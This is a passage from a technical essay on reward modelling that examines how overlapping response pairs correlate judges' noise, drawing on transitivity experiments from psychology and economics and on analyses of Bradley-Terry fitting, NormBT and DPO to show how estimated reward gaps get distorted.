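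Discarding undecided judgments inflates the estimated gap again. If the 70 percent of judges who missed the edit in the table declined to choose, the remaining 30 percent would prefer the better version 96 percent of the time, and the Case V estimate would again be 2.50 σ, five times the true gap. Undecided judgments are also common with text. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), annotators compared 120 pairs of answers, and 63 percent of their disagreements were between a tie and a definite preference. When two annotators both picked a side, they agreed well.

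### Where overlapping pairs come from

The most common reason that responses in reward-modelling datasets overlap is probably that one policy wrote both. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 language models to each of 100 open-ended requests. It measured similarity by comparing the responses' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. For 79 percent of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity between responses was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses drawn at random from the whole collection. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, and sometimes shared whole phrases.

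These figures overstate how much the responses share. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 to 32 percent of response pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains, but much of the score reflects only a shared topic and style.

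Noise can cancel even between responses that have no sentence in common. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the 750 responses compared time to a river. A judge who is tired of that metaphor will mark down both responses in most pairs, whatever words they use. Cancellation depends on how similarly the judges' errors and tastes affect the two responses, which neither word counts nor embeddings measure directly.

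Other methods produce overlapping responses by design. In tree search, a program extends a partial response in several ways and compares the results, so two branches share all the text before they split. If they split late, only the last few sentences differ. In critique-and-revise methods, a model criticizes and rewrites its own draft, and the draft is paired with the revision. The more the model rewrites, the less the two overlap. Developers also make minimal edits on purpose, such as inserting one false statement, so that the reward model learns which feature matters.

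Human editing produces pairs with overlapping text. *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2026) asked annotators to compare replies to hateful messages before and after editing. Although the researchers had chosen the most heavily edited pairs, the annotators said the two versions often seemed very similar. They preferred the edited versions overall but agreed little about individual pairs. Lapses or a large pair-specific error could explain the low agreement, but so could edits of little value.

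With trajectories, overlap often comes from a common starting point. In two experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people compared 500 pairs of segments from a delivery task, and both segments in a pair began in the same state. Another experiment in the paper used different starting states. Someone who misjudges how favourable a starting state is will make the same mistake about both segments if they share that state, but not if they start in different ones.

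### Agreement can stay flat as overlap grows

If overlap cancels noise, one might expect judges to agree more about overlapping responses. They need not, because overlap removes differences in value along with the noise. Suppose that two responses differ by k independent edits. Each edit changes the utility gap by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of v, and adds noise with a standard deviation of n to the comparison. Variances of independent terms add, so

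typical utility gap = v√k and noise of the difference = n√k.

The preference rate depends on the gap divided by the noise. The √k cancels in that ratio, so the distribution of preference rates is the same for every k. If the gaps and noise are normally distributed, the better response wins on average 1/2 + arctan(v/n)/π of the judgments, with the angle in radians. When v equals n, this is 75 percent, whether there is one edit or sixteen.

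Case V converts equal preference rates into equal gaps, so it gives pairs that differ by one edit the same typical gap as pairs that differ by sixteen. The true typical gap is four times as large with sixteen edits. The gaps estimated from a dataset could therefore be distorted fourfold even if agreement is the same at every level of overlap.

Pair-specific error makes agreement fall as overlap grows. If ω equals v and n, the better response wins 70 percent of the time with one edit and just under 75 percent with sixteen. The noise of the difference is 2.9 times larger with sixteen edits, so Case V exaggerates the one-edit gaps by that factor relative to the sixteen-edit gaps. A researcher who saw only the win rates might wrongly conclude that similar responses are noisier to compare.

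The values of deliberate improvements add up instead of partly offsetting each other. If each edit raises utility by exactly n, the preference rate is 84 percent after one edit and 98 percent after four. The true gap has quadrupled, but the Case V gap has only doubled. A reward model fitted to such pairs would undervalue a thorough revision relative to a small correction.

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report how often people agree about language-model responses at different levels of text overlap. The nearest results concern similarity in quality. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that experts agreed less when they compared six systems, several of them similarly good, than when they compared three systems of clearly different quality. But responses can be similar in quality without having similar text. Kadokawa and colleagues make the same point about robots,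 whose gaits may look nothing alike and still be equally far from what a person wants.

Jiang and colleagues have 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of responses, which could fill part of the gap. Their main analyses group the pairs by similarity in quality and by amount of disagreement, not by similarity of text. Even a graph of agreement against text similarity would not separate the effect of cancellation from that of smaller value differences. An analyst would have to compare pairs with equal utility gaps, and measure those gaps without using the comparisons themselves. The 18,750 ratings of single responses that Jiang and colleagues also collected could provide that measure.

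## Evidence that similarity sharpens human choice

A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. Offered a second bicycle, identical to the first except for a bell, the child still cannot decide between that bicycle and the pony, but immediately chooses it over the first bicycle. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2024) traces the example to the statistician L. J. Savage. In 1958, the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen published a version about a consumer who picks each of two bundles of goods half the time, because they differ in many ways that are hard to weigh. If someone adds a little to the first bundle, the consumer will always prefer the enlarged bundle to the original, but the addition will hardly settle the choice between the enlarged bundle and the second one.

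Bradley-Terry scores cannot reproduce this pattern. Suppose 99 percent of children prefer the bicycle with the bell to the plain one, and half prefer the plain one to the pony. The formula then gives the plain bicycle and the pony equal scores, and scores the bicycle with the bell ln 99, or 4.60, points above both. It therefore predicts that 99 percent of children will also prefer the bicycle with the bell to the pony.

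### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Stochastic transitivity extends this rule to choices that vary. Suppose judges prefer A to B at rate p and B to C at rate q, where both rates are at least one half. Stochastic transitivity has three common forms.

| Form | Rate at which judges must prefer A to C | If p = 60% and q = 80% |
|---|---|---|
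| Weak | At least one half | At least 50% |
| Moderate | Above the smaller of p and q, unless all three rates are equal | Above 60% |
| Strong | At least the larger of p and q, and above it if both exceed one half | Above 80% |

Any model in which the preference rate depends only on a score difference, and rises with it, implies the strong form. If p and q are at least one half, neither the score gap from A to B nor the gap from B to C is negative. The gap from A to C is their sum, so it is at least as large as either one, and the preference rate for A over C is therefore at least as large as both p and q. Bradley-Terry and Case V also predict a specific rate for A over C, which is about 86 percent in both models when p and q are 60 and 80 percent.

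Replacing the logistic curve with a different one would not explain violations of strong transitivity. In 1969 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Edward Russo proved that strong transitivity holds exactly when each option has a single score and the preference rate rises with the first option's score and falls with the second's. If people violate strong transitivity, their choices must therefore depend on something besides a single score for each option.

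### Rectangles, gambles and frog calls

Tversky and Russo also ran an experiment that avoids the main difficulty with text, which is that nobody can measure the utility gap independently. Prison inmates in Michigan saw two rectangles on a screen and earned a reward for picking the one with the larger area. He and Natenzon (2023) report in *Random Choice and Differentiation* that the experiment used ten rectangles, in five sizes and two shapes. One shape was five times as tall as it was wide, and the other was 1.5 times as tall. In 3,744 trials, the inmates compared the middle-sized rectangle of each shape with smaller and larger rectangles of both shapes.

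When one rectangle was slightly larger than another of similar shape, the inmates picked the larger one 85 percent of the time. When the difference in area was the same but the shapes differed, they picked the larger one only 67 percent of the time. They picked equally between rectangles of equal area and different shapes, so strong transitivity would have required them to pick the larger rectangle at least 85 percent of the time even when the shapes differed.

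These rates can be used to estimate how much noise cancelled. The normal deviates are 1.04 for 85 percent and 0.44 for 67 percent. Since both pairs had the same difference in area, the noise of the difference must have been about 2.4 times as large for the dissimilar pair, if the noise was normal. Under Case V, the estimated difference in area would be about 2.4 times as large for the similar pair. If the noise terms were equally variable, uncorrelated for the dissimilar pair and free of pair-specific error, their correlation in the similar pair was about 0.82.

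He and Natenzon found a further violation in data from *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice* (Soltani, De Martino and Camerer, 2012). Twenty-one male students considered a gamble with a 70 percent chance of about $20 and a riskier gamble with a 30 percent chance of a larger prize. The researchers had adjusted the larger prize so that each student would like the two gambles equally. The two gambles appeared with a third, the decoy, for eight seconds. Then one of the three disappeared, and the student had two seconds to choose between the remaining two.

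One decoy offered better odds and a larger prize than the safer gamble. Students chose it over the safer gamble 95 percent of the time, but over the riskier gamble only 78 percent of the time. Another decoy had worse odds and a smaller prize than the safer gamble. Students chose it 4 percent of the time over the safer gamble and 33 percent of the time over the riskier gamble.

The experiment tested how decoys influence the choice between the other two gambles. Students could choose a decoy only on the third of trials included to disguise this purpose. The percentages presumably come from those trials, which Soltani and colleagues discarded. Most students also failed to choose the two main gambles equally often once decoys were present, so the intended indifference was only approximate. But no single preference between those gambles would make Bradley-Terry fit the rates for both decoys. Students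 would have to prefer the riskier gamble 84 percent of the time to fit the rates for the first decoy, and the safer gamble 92 percent of the time to fit those for the second.

The same pattern occurs in animals. In *Irrationality in mate choice revealed by túngara frogs* (2015), Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan let female frogs choose between simulated male calls that differed in speed and attractiveness. The frogs chose call B over call A in 63 percent of 118 tests, A over C in 84 percent of 90, and B over C in 69 percent of 90. Given the first two results, strong transitivity requires more than 84 percent for B over C, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts 90 percent. If the tests were independent, the 15-point shortfall from 84 percent has a standard error of about 6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

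Natenzon (2015), in *Comment on “Irrationality in mate choice revealed by túngara frogs”*, points out that A and C were closer than B and C on both features. Since the frogs preferred B to A, the value gap between B and C should be larger than the gap between A and C, yet the frogs made more mistakes about B and C. A and B were also closer than B and C, but the frogs found A and B the hardest pair to choose between. Natenzon explains this by suggesting that A and B were nearly equal in value. This is plausible, but the data cannot test it independently because the choices are the only measure of the calls' value.

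Natenzon stresses that similarity makes a comparison more reliable only if the value gap stays fixed. In the rectangle experiment, a larger difference in area, which He and Natenzon (2023) call vertical differentiation, made rectangles of the same shape less alike and easier to compare. A difference in shape, which they call horizontal differentiation, also made rectangles less alike, but harder to compare. In the model they fitted to the experiment, one dissimilar pair had about five times as much horizontal differentiation as a similar pair with the same difference in area.

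### Correlated noise or one noisy option

Strong transitivity can fail even when the noise terms are independent. If one option is much harder to judge than the others, every comparison with it will be noisy, as in Thurstone's Case III. For example, this model reproduces all three of the frogs' preference rates if A and C are equally noisy and B is about 8.5 times as noisy as either. The riskier gamble may likewise have been harder for the students to value than the safer one.

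The rectangles are better evidence of correlation, because the inmates compared each shape both with itself and with the other shape. If the noise were independent, the noise variance for a mixed pair would be the average of the variances for the two kinds of same-shape pair, so mixed pairs could not be harder than both. But He and Natenzon got a good fit with one steep curve for both kinds of same-shape pair and a flatter curve for mixed pairs, which independent noise cannot explain even if its size differs between the shapes.

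### The moderate utility model

The psychologist Henry Halff proposed a formula in 1976 that allows for these violations by dividing the utility gap by a distance between the options:

P(A preferred to B) = F( (u(A) − u(B)) / d(A, B) ).

F is an increasing function with F(x) = 1 − F(−x), such as the normal or logistic curve. The distance d is zero only between an option and itself, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. If d is the same for every pair, the formula again depends only on the utility gap.

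He and Natenzon proved that the preference rates for a finite set of options fit this moderate utility model if and only if they are moderately transitive. The proof that the model implies moderate transitivity is short. Let the gaps from A to B and from B to C be g1 and g2, and the distances d1 and d2. The gap from A to C is g1 + g2, and the distance is at most d1 + d2. The ratio of gap to distance for A and C is therefore at least (g1 + g2) / (d1 + d2), which lies between g1/d1 and g2/d2, so the preference rate for A over C is at least the smaller of the other two rates. A further step shows that it equals the smaller rate only if all three rates are equal.

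In the other direction, He and Natenzon construct a utility and a distance from the preference rates. Each option's utility is its rank, and the distance between two options is their difference in rank multiplied by a number that is larger for weaker preferences. Moderate transitivity ensures that these distances obey the triangle inequality. Because the utilities are only ranks, a perfect fit does not show how large the true utility gaps are.

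The model still rules out many patterns of choice. If judges prefer A to B and B to C 95 percent of the time, weak transitivity would allow them to prefer A to C only 51 percent of the time, but moderate transitivity requires at least 95 percent. When three options have a known order of preference and the three rates all differ, weak transitivity allows all six orderings of the rates by size, moderate transitivity allows four and strong transitivity allows two. With five options, moderate transitivity allows fewer than one in seventeen of the orderings that weak transitivity allows. Data nevertheless tend to satisfy moderate transitivity. A 1992 review by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited by He and Natenzon, found frequent violations of strong transitivity and only a few of the weaker forms.

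### Correlated probit and nested logit

Thurstone's full law, also known as correlated probit, is a moderate utility model. F is the normal cumulative distribution function, and the distance between two options is the standard deviation of the difference in their noise. This distance satisfies the triangle inequality because the standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations. The inequality still holds if pair-specific error of the same size is added to every pair.

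Nested logit, which the economist Daniel McFadden introduced in 1978, is the logistic counterpart. The analyst sorts the options into groups called nests. The log-odds of preferring A to B are u(A) − u(B) if A and B are in different nests, and (u(A) − u(B)) / λ if they are in the same nest, where λ is at most 1.

The divisor λ depends on the correlation ρ between the two noise terms in a pair. Each term follows a Gumbel distribution with variance π²/6, so the variance of their difference is (π²/3)(1 − ρ). Within a nest, this difference follows a logistic distribution with variance (π²/3)λ². Setting the two variances equal gives λ = √(1 − ρ). A Bradley-Terry model fitted to pairs from one nest therefore overestimates the gap by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ), the same inflation factor as in Case V.

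With a correlation of 0.96, λ is 0.2. When two responses differ in utility by 0.5, judges then choose the better one in 92 percent of comparisons within a nest and 62 percent of comparisons between nests. Nested logit is too coarse for most text because it gives every pair in a nest the same correlation, while responses can overlap by any amount.

Tversky's 1972 elimination-by-aspects model is another special case and handles degrees of overlap directly. Each option is a collection of valuable features, and features that both options share don't affect the choice. The probability of choosing A is the value of A's unshared features divided by the total value of both options' unshared features. Suppose the plain bicycle and the pony share no features and are each worth 10, and a bell is worth 0.5. The model predicts that people always choose the bicycle with the bell over the plain one, but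 choose it over the pony only 10.5/20.5, or 51 percent, of the time.

Some groups of people make choices that no moderate utility model fits. If a third of judges rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. These rates violate even weak transitivity, although every judge is consistent.

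### Trade-offs between features

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, argue that ease of comparison depends on trade-offs as well as on likeness. A choice is easiest when one option is at least as good as the other on every feature, a relationship called dominance. It becomes harder as the advantages of one option have to outweigh more disadvantages. For options with several features, they measure ease by the ratio

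value gap / dissimilarity = |sum of the feature gaps| / sum of the |feature gaps|,

where each feature gap is in units of value. The ratio is 1 under dominance and falls towards 0 as gains and losses offset each other. This is again a moderate utility model, with dissimilarity as the distance.

One of their examples has three phone plans. The first costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte, the second $11 plus $3.45, and the third $32 plus $1.60. For a customer who uses 11.35 gigabytes a month, the second and third plans both save $11.30 compared with the first. The second plan's fee is only five cents higher, so its ratio is 0.99. The third plan saves $32.35 on data but costs $21.05 more in fees, so its ratio is 0.21.

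Shubatt and Yang tested the ratio, with suitable versions for payments and lotteries, on three large datasets.

| Choices between | Different problems | Error rate at the highest and lowest ratios | Variation in error rates that the ratio explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone plans | 662 | About 5%, rising about fivefold | 32% |
| Delayed payments | 1,097 | About 5% and 50% | 60% |
| Lotteries | Nearly 10,000 | Errors fall strongly as the ratio rises | 45% |

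The first two datasets contain more than 66,000 decisions, and the third, which Shubatt and Yang compiled from earlier studies, contains more than a million. For phone plans, both errors and changes of mind on repeated problems were more than four times as common at the lowest ratios as at the highest. People were also less sure of their answers when the ratio was low. In all three datasets, errors were still more common at low ratios after Shubatt and Yang controlled for the value gap.

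The phone plans provide the clearest evidence, because arithmetic determines the right answer. Participants chose for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew, and earned more if they picked the cheaper plan. For payments and lotteries, an error is a departure from preferences that Shubatt and Yang estimated from the choices. Their model predicted those choices better than the leading alternatives. For phone plans, it explained 36 percent of the variation in choices, about the same as the 34 percent explained by another model, in which people give less weight to a feature that varies widely. The two models together explained 42 percent, so neither is a complete account.

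If the theory applies to text, an edit that improves one feature and harms none has a ratio of 1 whether the improvement is large or small, so judges would prefer the better version at the same high rate. At the 5 percent error rate seen with phone plans, Bradley-Terry would give small and large improvements the same gap of 2.94. A revision that adds detail but makes a response less clear could have a low ratio, even if it leaves 95 percent of the text unchanged.

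Correlated noise cannot fully capture this behaviour. Suppose one editor corrects a fact in a draft and another improves its tone. Judges may almost always prefer each new version to the draft and still struggle to choose between the two. But if nearly all the noise cancels between each version and the draft, nearly all of it must also cancel between the two versions. For example, suppose the correction is worth 2, the better tone is worth 1, and each version beats the draft 99 percent of the time. If the noise is normal, the triangle inequality implies that judges prefer the corrected version to the other at least 78 percent of the time. Shubatt and Yang make this objection to the model in Natenzon (2019), *Random Choice and Learning*, which uses correlated noise to represent ease of comparison. Their own model avoids the problem because its preference rate reaches its maximum at a ratio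 of 1, while the normal curve reaches certainty only at an infinite ratio.

### From phone plans to long texts

Not all experiments support a moderate utility model. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) showed that people make consistent, predictable intransitive choices under certain conditions. No utility scale can fit a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A, whatever distances the model assigns between the options. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) found that people who repeatedly faced the same pairs of lotteries varied their choices. The variation depended on conflicts between prominent features, such as the chances of extreme outcomes, and neither task difficulty nor cognitive load explained it. This agrees with Shubatt and Yang that trade-offs matter, but if people vary their choices on purpose, a preference rate near one half need not mean that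 they find the comparison hard.

The experiments on rectangles, gambles, frog calls and phone plans suggest that constant noise in the difference is a poor default assumption for pairs that vary in similarity, since it failed for perception, for money and even in another species. They are much weaker evidence of the size of the effect in text, because none of them used text. The factor of 2.4 for rectangles depends on those shapes and that difference in area, so it can't be used to estimate the correlation between two drafts of an essay.

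Long responses also make it harder to benefit from similarity. Someone comparing rectangles sees both at once, and someone comparing phone plans can compare the fees directly. A reader of two long responses must remember one while reading the other to work out which passages match and which differ. Anything the reader overlooks could offset some of the cancellation. The benefit should be greatest for short responses, or for edits that readers can easily locate.

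Dominance is also harder to define for text. Everyone prefers a lower fee, but annotators disagree about whether a longer answer or a numbered list is an improvement. Shubatt and Yang recommend their measure for features that people rank in the same way, and consider He and Natenzon's 2023 model more suitable when people disagree about which direction is better. Annotators agree that a corrected date is better but disagree about changes of layout, so a dataset that contains both kinds of edit may need more than one measure of distance.

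## What a single fitted score does with unequal correlations

A standard reward model does not measure the distance between responses. It gives each response one score, regardless of which response the judge compared it with. When some pairs overlap heavily and others don't, preference rates can violate strong transitivity, and then no set of scores reproduces them all. Fitting the model still produces scores, which a calculation with three responses illustrates.

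### Three responses and one fit

Responses A and B answer the same prompt and both have a utility of 0. A′ is A with one correction, which raises its utility to 0.5. The noise in each response is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in A and A′ has a correlation of 0.96, the noise in B is uncorrelated with either, and there is no pair-specific error. The standard deviation of the noise difference is therefore √(2 × 0.04), or 0.28, for A′ and A, and √2, or 1.41, for each pair that includes B. Each pair's preference rate is the standard normal cumulative probability at its utility gap divided by this standard deviation.

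| Comparison | Utility gap | Noise of the difference | Preference rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A′ over A | 0.5 | 0.28 | 96% | 3.22 |
| A′ over B | 0.5 | 1.41 | 64% | 0.57 |
| B over A | 0 | 1.41 | 50% | 0 |

In a Bradley-Terry fit, the score difference between A′ and A must equal the difference between A′ and B plus the difference between B and A. The log-odds don't add up this way, since 0.57 plus 0 is far from 3.22, so the fit can't match all three.

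Suppose the dataset contains equal numbers of the three comparisons. Let x be the lead of A′ over A and y its lead over B, so that B leads A by x − y. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, differentiate the average loss with respect to one response's score and set the result to zero. At the minimum, the win rates that the scores predict for a response have the same total as its observed win rates. For A′ and B this means

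logistic(x) + logistic(y) = 0.96 + 0.64 = 1.60,

logistic(−y) + logistic(x − y) = 0.36 + 0.50 = 0.86.

The equation for A is redundant, because every loss for one response is a win for another. The solution is x = 1.65 and y = 1.15, which makes the left-hand sides 0.84 + 0.76 and 0.24 + 0.62. B therefore scores 0.50 above A, although the two are equally good and judges who compare them split evenly.

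If all the noise had been independent, A′ would have led both A and B by 0.57. The fit makes A′'s lead over A 2.9 times too large and its lead over B twice too large, even though B overlaps with neither A nor A′. It also gives B a false lead over A, almost as large as the 0.57 by which A′ should lead A.

Halpern and colleagues prove that when every response can have its own score, the fitted scores rank responses by their average win rate against the responses they might meet. Voting theorists call this average the Borda count. It is 80 percent for A′, 43 percent for B and 27 percent for A. The Borda count depends on how often a response loses, not on how much worse it is. B therefore ends up above A, even though both are worse than A′ by 0.5, because B loses to A′ 64 percent of the time and A loses to it 96 percent of the time.

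Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the same result for hidden context, their term for anything that influences judgments but is not an input to the reward model. Their examples include differences in taste between annotators and random errors of judgment. Hidden context doesn't spoil the ranking if preference rates depend only on the utility gap, as in Case V, because a better response then has a higher preference rate against every opponent and so a higher average. Unequal correlations remove that guarantee, because the preference rate then depends on the opponent's similarity as well as its quality.

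### What the fit converges to

Collecting more judgments of the same three pairs would not move the scores towards the true utilities. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of the mismatch between true and predicted preference rates. For a true rate p and a predicted rate q, the mismatch is the KL divergence

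p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

and each pair's weight is the frequency with which it appears in the data. With unlimited data, training therefore converges to the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true rates in this sense.

The closest model need not have the right utilities. In the example, the fitted scores, which rank B above A, have an average mismatch of 0.048 nats. Scores that put A′ 0.57 above both A and B match two of the three rates exactly, but they predict 64 percent instead of 96 for A′ over A, and their average mismatch is 0.103. The loss is thus lower for the fitted scores than for the true utilities, so a better optimizer would only find the wrong scores more reliably.

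Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem on synthetic data with 16 items. They altered Bradley-Terry preference rates so that no scores could reproduce them, while keeping the closest Bradley-Terry model the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error relative to that closest model fell from 0.25 to 0.07. But the predicted preference rates were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the unaltered data.

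Because the weights are frequencies, the scores also depend on which pairs the developers chose to compare. The table below varies how often A and A′ are compared.

| Comparisons of A′ with A, for each comparison of the other two kinds | Lead of A′ over A | Lead of A′ over B | Lead of B over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.15 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2.47 | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| Approaching infinity | 3.22 | 2.10 | 1.11 |

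The judges and their preferences are the same in every row, so a correctly specified model would give the same answer for every mix, apart from sampling error.

The fitted scores also depend on the fitting rule. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines scores as the least-squares fit to the log-odds, which exists whether or not the Bradley-Terry model holds. Applied to the three responses with equal weights, this rule puts A′ 2.33 above A and 1.45 above B, so B leads A by 0.88. The usual loss gives a smaller error because the logistic curve is nearly flat at high preference rates, so a large change in the score gap barely changes the prediction there.

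The error is largest when nobody compares A with B. The fit can then match both remaining rates exactly, with leads of 3.22 and 0.57, which puts B 2.65 above A. The scores predict that 93 percent of judges will prefer B to A, and no observation contradicts this prediction.

### When each response appears only once

Most reward-modelling datasets resemble that last case, because their comparisons form few or no loops. Isolated pairs cannot conflict directly, so the error spreads instead through features shared by responses to different prompts.

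A simplified reward model might score a response by adding up a weight for each good feature. Two such features are accuracy on one point of fact and a helpful example, each of which raises utility by 0.5. The developers teach accuracy with edited pairs, in which one version contains a factual error and the other doesn't, and the noise in the two versions has a correlation of 0.96. The presence of a helpful example varies only between responses that are otherwise equally good and have independent noise.

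Judges then prefer the accurate version 96 percent of the time and the response with the example 64 percent of the time. Case V gives accuracy a weight of 2.5 and the example a weight of 0.5, a fivefold difference even though the two features are equally valuable. In Bradley-Terry units the weights are 3.22 and 0.57, a ratio of 5.7.

The data don't reveal the problem, because the weights reproduce both preference rates exactly and will predict new pairs just as well if developers construct them in the same way. The errors appear when a response with one feature is compared with a response with the other. Suppose response C is accurate on the point of fact but has no other merits, while D contains the error but has four merits, each worth 0.5 and learned from independent pairs. D's utility is 2 and C's is 0.5. If their noise is independent, 86 percent of judges will prefer D, but the reward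 model scores C at 3.22 and D at 2.27.

Varied data reduces the distortion. If half of the pairs that differ in accuracy are edited and half are independent, the preference rate is 80 percent and the weight is 1.39, about 2.4 times its correct value. If one pair in ten is edited, the weight is 0.71, or 1.25 times its correct value. The distortion is likely to be largest for features that developers teach almost entirely through small edits. These calculations assume that judges notice the edits. If judges missed some, the weight would be lower.

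Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry model can represent the preferences whenever the chosen and rejected responses come from two sources that are independent given the prompt. Making the chosen response by editing the rejected one strongly violates this condition, and they suggest treating such data as a sign that the model may be wrong. The model can still fit some edited data, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. When each response has its own score, edited pairs that share no responses with other pairs fit perfectly, as the accuracy pairs do here, but a perfect fit is no evidence that the weights are comparable across features.

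### Slow learning from similar pairs

These results describe where training would end if it ran to the minimum of the loss. Real training stops earlier, and it moves at different speeds for different pairs. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, analyse the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss, which determines the size of each training step. They show that its norm is at most

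(1 − predicted rate for the chosen response) × k × ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖,

where h is the network's internal representation of a response just before the layer that produces the score, and k depends on the network. The first factor is the prediction error. The last is the distance between the two representations, so a pair of near-identical responses produces a small step even when the model ranks them wrongly. The bound assumes that the network is smooth. For the final layer alone, the formula is exact, with k equal to 1.

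Measurements agree with the analysis. Xie and colleagues found that, among pairs with nearly equal prediction errors, gradients were larger when the two responses' representations were further apart. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, pairs from the reasoning category had both the closest representations and the smallest gradients. A typical pair in this category consists of a correct program and the same program with one bug.

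Slow learning can temporarily offset the inflation. If training changes only the final layer, each step alters that layer's weights in proportion to the difference between a pair's representations, so the pair's reward gap changes in proportion to the squared distance between them. Suppose the edited pair's representations are one fifth as far apart as the independent pair's, and the two differences point in unrelated directions. Starting from equal scores, the average prediction errors are 0.46 for the edited pair and 0.14 for the independent pair, but the independent pair's gap grows about 7.5 times as fast. The model therefore undervalues the correction early in training. The edited pair's gap later passes the right value, 0.57, and continues towards 3.22. When training stops determines whether the final model gives accuracy too much or too little weight.

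Xie and colleagues propose NormBT to remedy the slow learning. It divides each pair's loss by the distance between the representations of its two responses, then multiplies it by a running average of such distances. Accuracy on reasoning pairs rose by 3.3 to 7.6 percentage points across four combinations of base model and training data. For gemma-2b-it trained on the Unified-Feedback dataset, it rose from 75.4 to 80.7 percent.

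Better accuracy on similar pairs does not imply better-spaced scores. If the representations of A and A′ are one fifth as far apart as those of the other pairs, NormBT counts their comparison five times as heavily. This is the third row of the table above, where B's false lead over A grows from 0.50 to 0.84. The model with correlated noise predicts this growth, and Xie and colleagues did not test for it.

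In one test, the reward model had to pick the best of up to 402 responses to a prompt, which involves many pairs without deliberate edits. A larger reward model gave higher scores to the responses chosen with NormBT. This is evidence against serious harm to the ranking, but the larger model was trained on the whole Unified-Feedback collection, so it may share distortions that come from how people compared the pairs.

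### Near-certain preferences

Overlap also produces preference rates close to 100 percent, where a small error in the rate corresponds to a large error in the score. If a correction is worth 0.5 and the noise correlation is 0.98, judges prefer the corrected version 99.4 percent of the time, and the log-odds are 5.1. At a correlation of 0.99, the rate is 99.98 percent and the log-odds are 8.5. An increase of about half a percentage point in the preference rate thus increases the reward gap by two thirds.

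Sun and colleagues' convergence theorem reflects this difficulty. It assumes that near-certain preferences are rare, and its bound on the error in a reward gap contains the factor 1 / (p(1 − p)), where p is the preference rate. The factor is 4.3 when the rate is 64 percent and 26 when it is 96 percent. Sun and colleagues conclude that compared responses should have similar rewards, which would keep the rates moderate if noise were constant. But responses that overlap can be close in reward and still produce near-certain preferences.

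A small sample makes the problem worse because the judges may all prefer the same response. At a correlation of 0.99, 100 judges would all prefer the corrected version 98 percent of the time, and no finite gap would then minimize the loss for that pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues penalize large scores because their loss may otherwise have no minimum. In practice, the size of the gap then depends on such penalties, when training stops, and what the network has learned from other pairs.

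Errors in near-certain preference rates also spread to other comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, the rates for any two pairs among three options determine the rate for the third pair. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, prove that the third rate can become arbitrarily sensitive to one of the other two as that one approaches 0 or 1. In their example, 99 percent of people prefer option 1 to option 2, and 2 percent prefer option 2 to option 3. Two trained models both learn the 2 percent rate exactly, but one learns 99.99 percent in place of 99 and the other learns 98.01 percent. By the paper's own formula, the first model predicts that 99.5 percent of people prefer option 1 to option 3 and the second predicts 50 percent, although the paper prints 96 percent for the first model.

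The extreme sensitivity arises only when two strong preferences offset each other. With A, A′ and B, where nobody compares A with B, a one-point change in the 96 percent rate changes the implied preference for B over A by only about 1.7 points. The sensitivity is greater when a response loses almost every comparison with both its edited version and a third response, because the implied preference between those two then depends on the difference between two large, uncertain score gaps.

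Xu and Kankanhalli also trained a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. They fixed one preference rate at 99 percent, varied another from 0 to 100 percent, and gave the model no data on the remaining pair. As the varied rate changed gradually, the model's preference on that remaining pair switched abruptly from near 0 to near 1. Some of the jumps did not fall where the theory predicted, and Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that the model's prior biases or difficulties in training may be the cause.

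### Direct preference optimization

That experiment used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces the reward score with

β ln( probability of the response under the policy / its probability under the starting policy ),

where β is a constant that controls how far the policy may move. Since the loss is the same, a sufficiently flexible policy converges to the same reward gaps, including the inflated ones. With β set to 1, fitting the edited pair exactly multiplies the odds of producing A′ instead of A by 25. With independent noise the factor would be 1.8.

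The policy must also make this change in a small part of the text. A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the words and word fragments a language model produces one at a time. If two responses have the same opening, the tokens in that opening contribute equally to both sums and cancel in the loss, so the entire gap must come from the text after the responses diverge.

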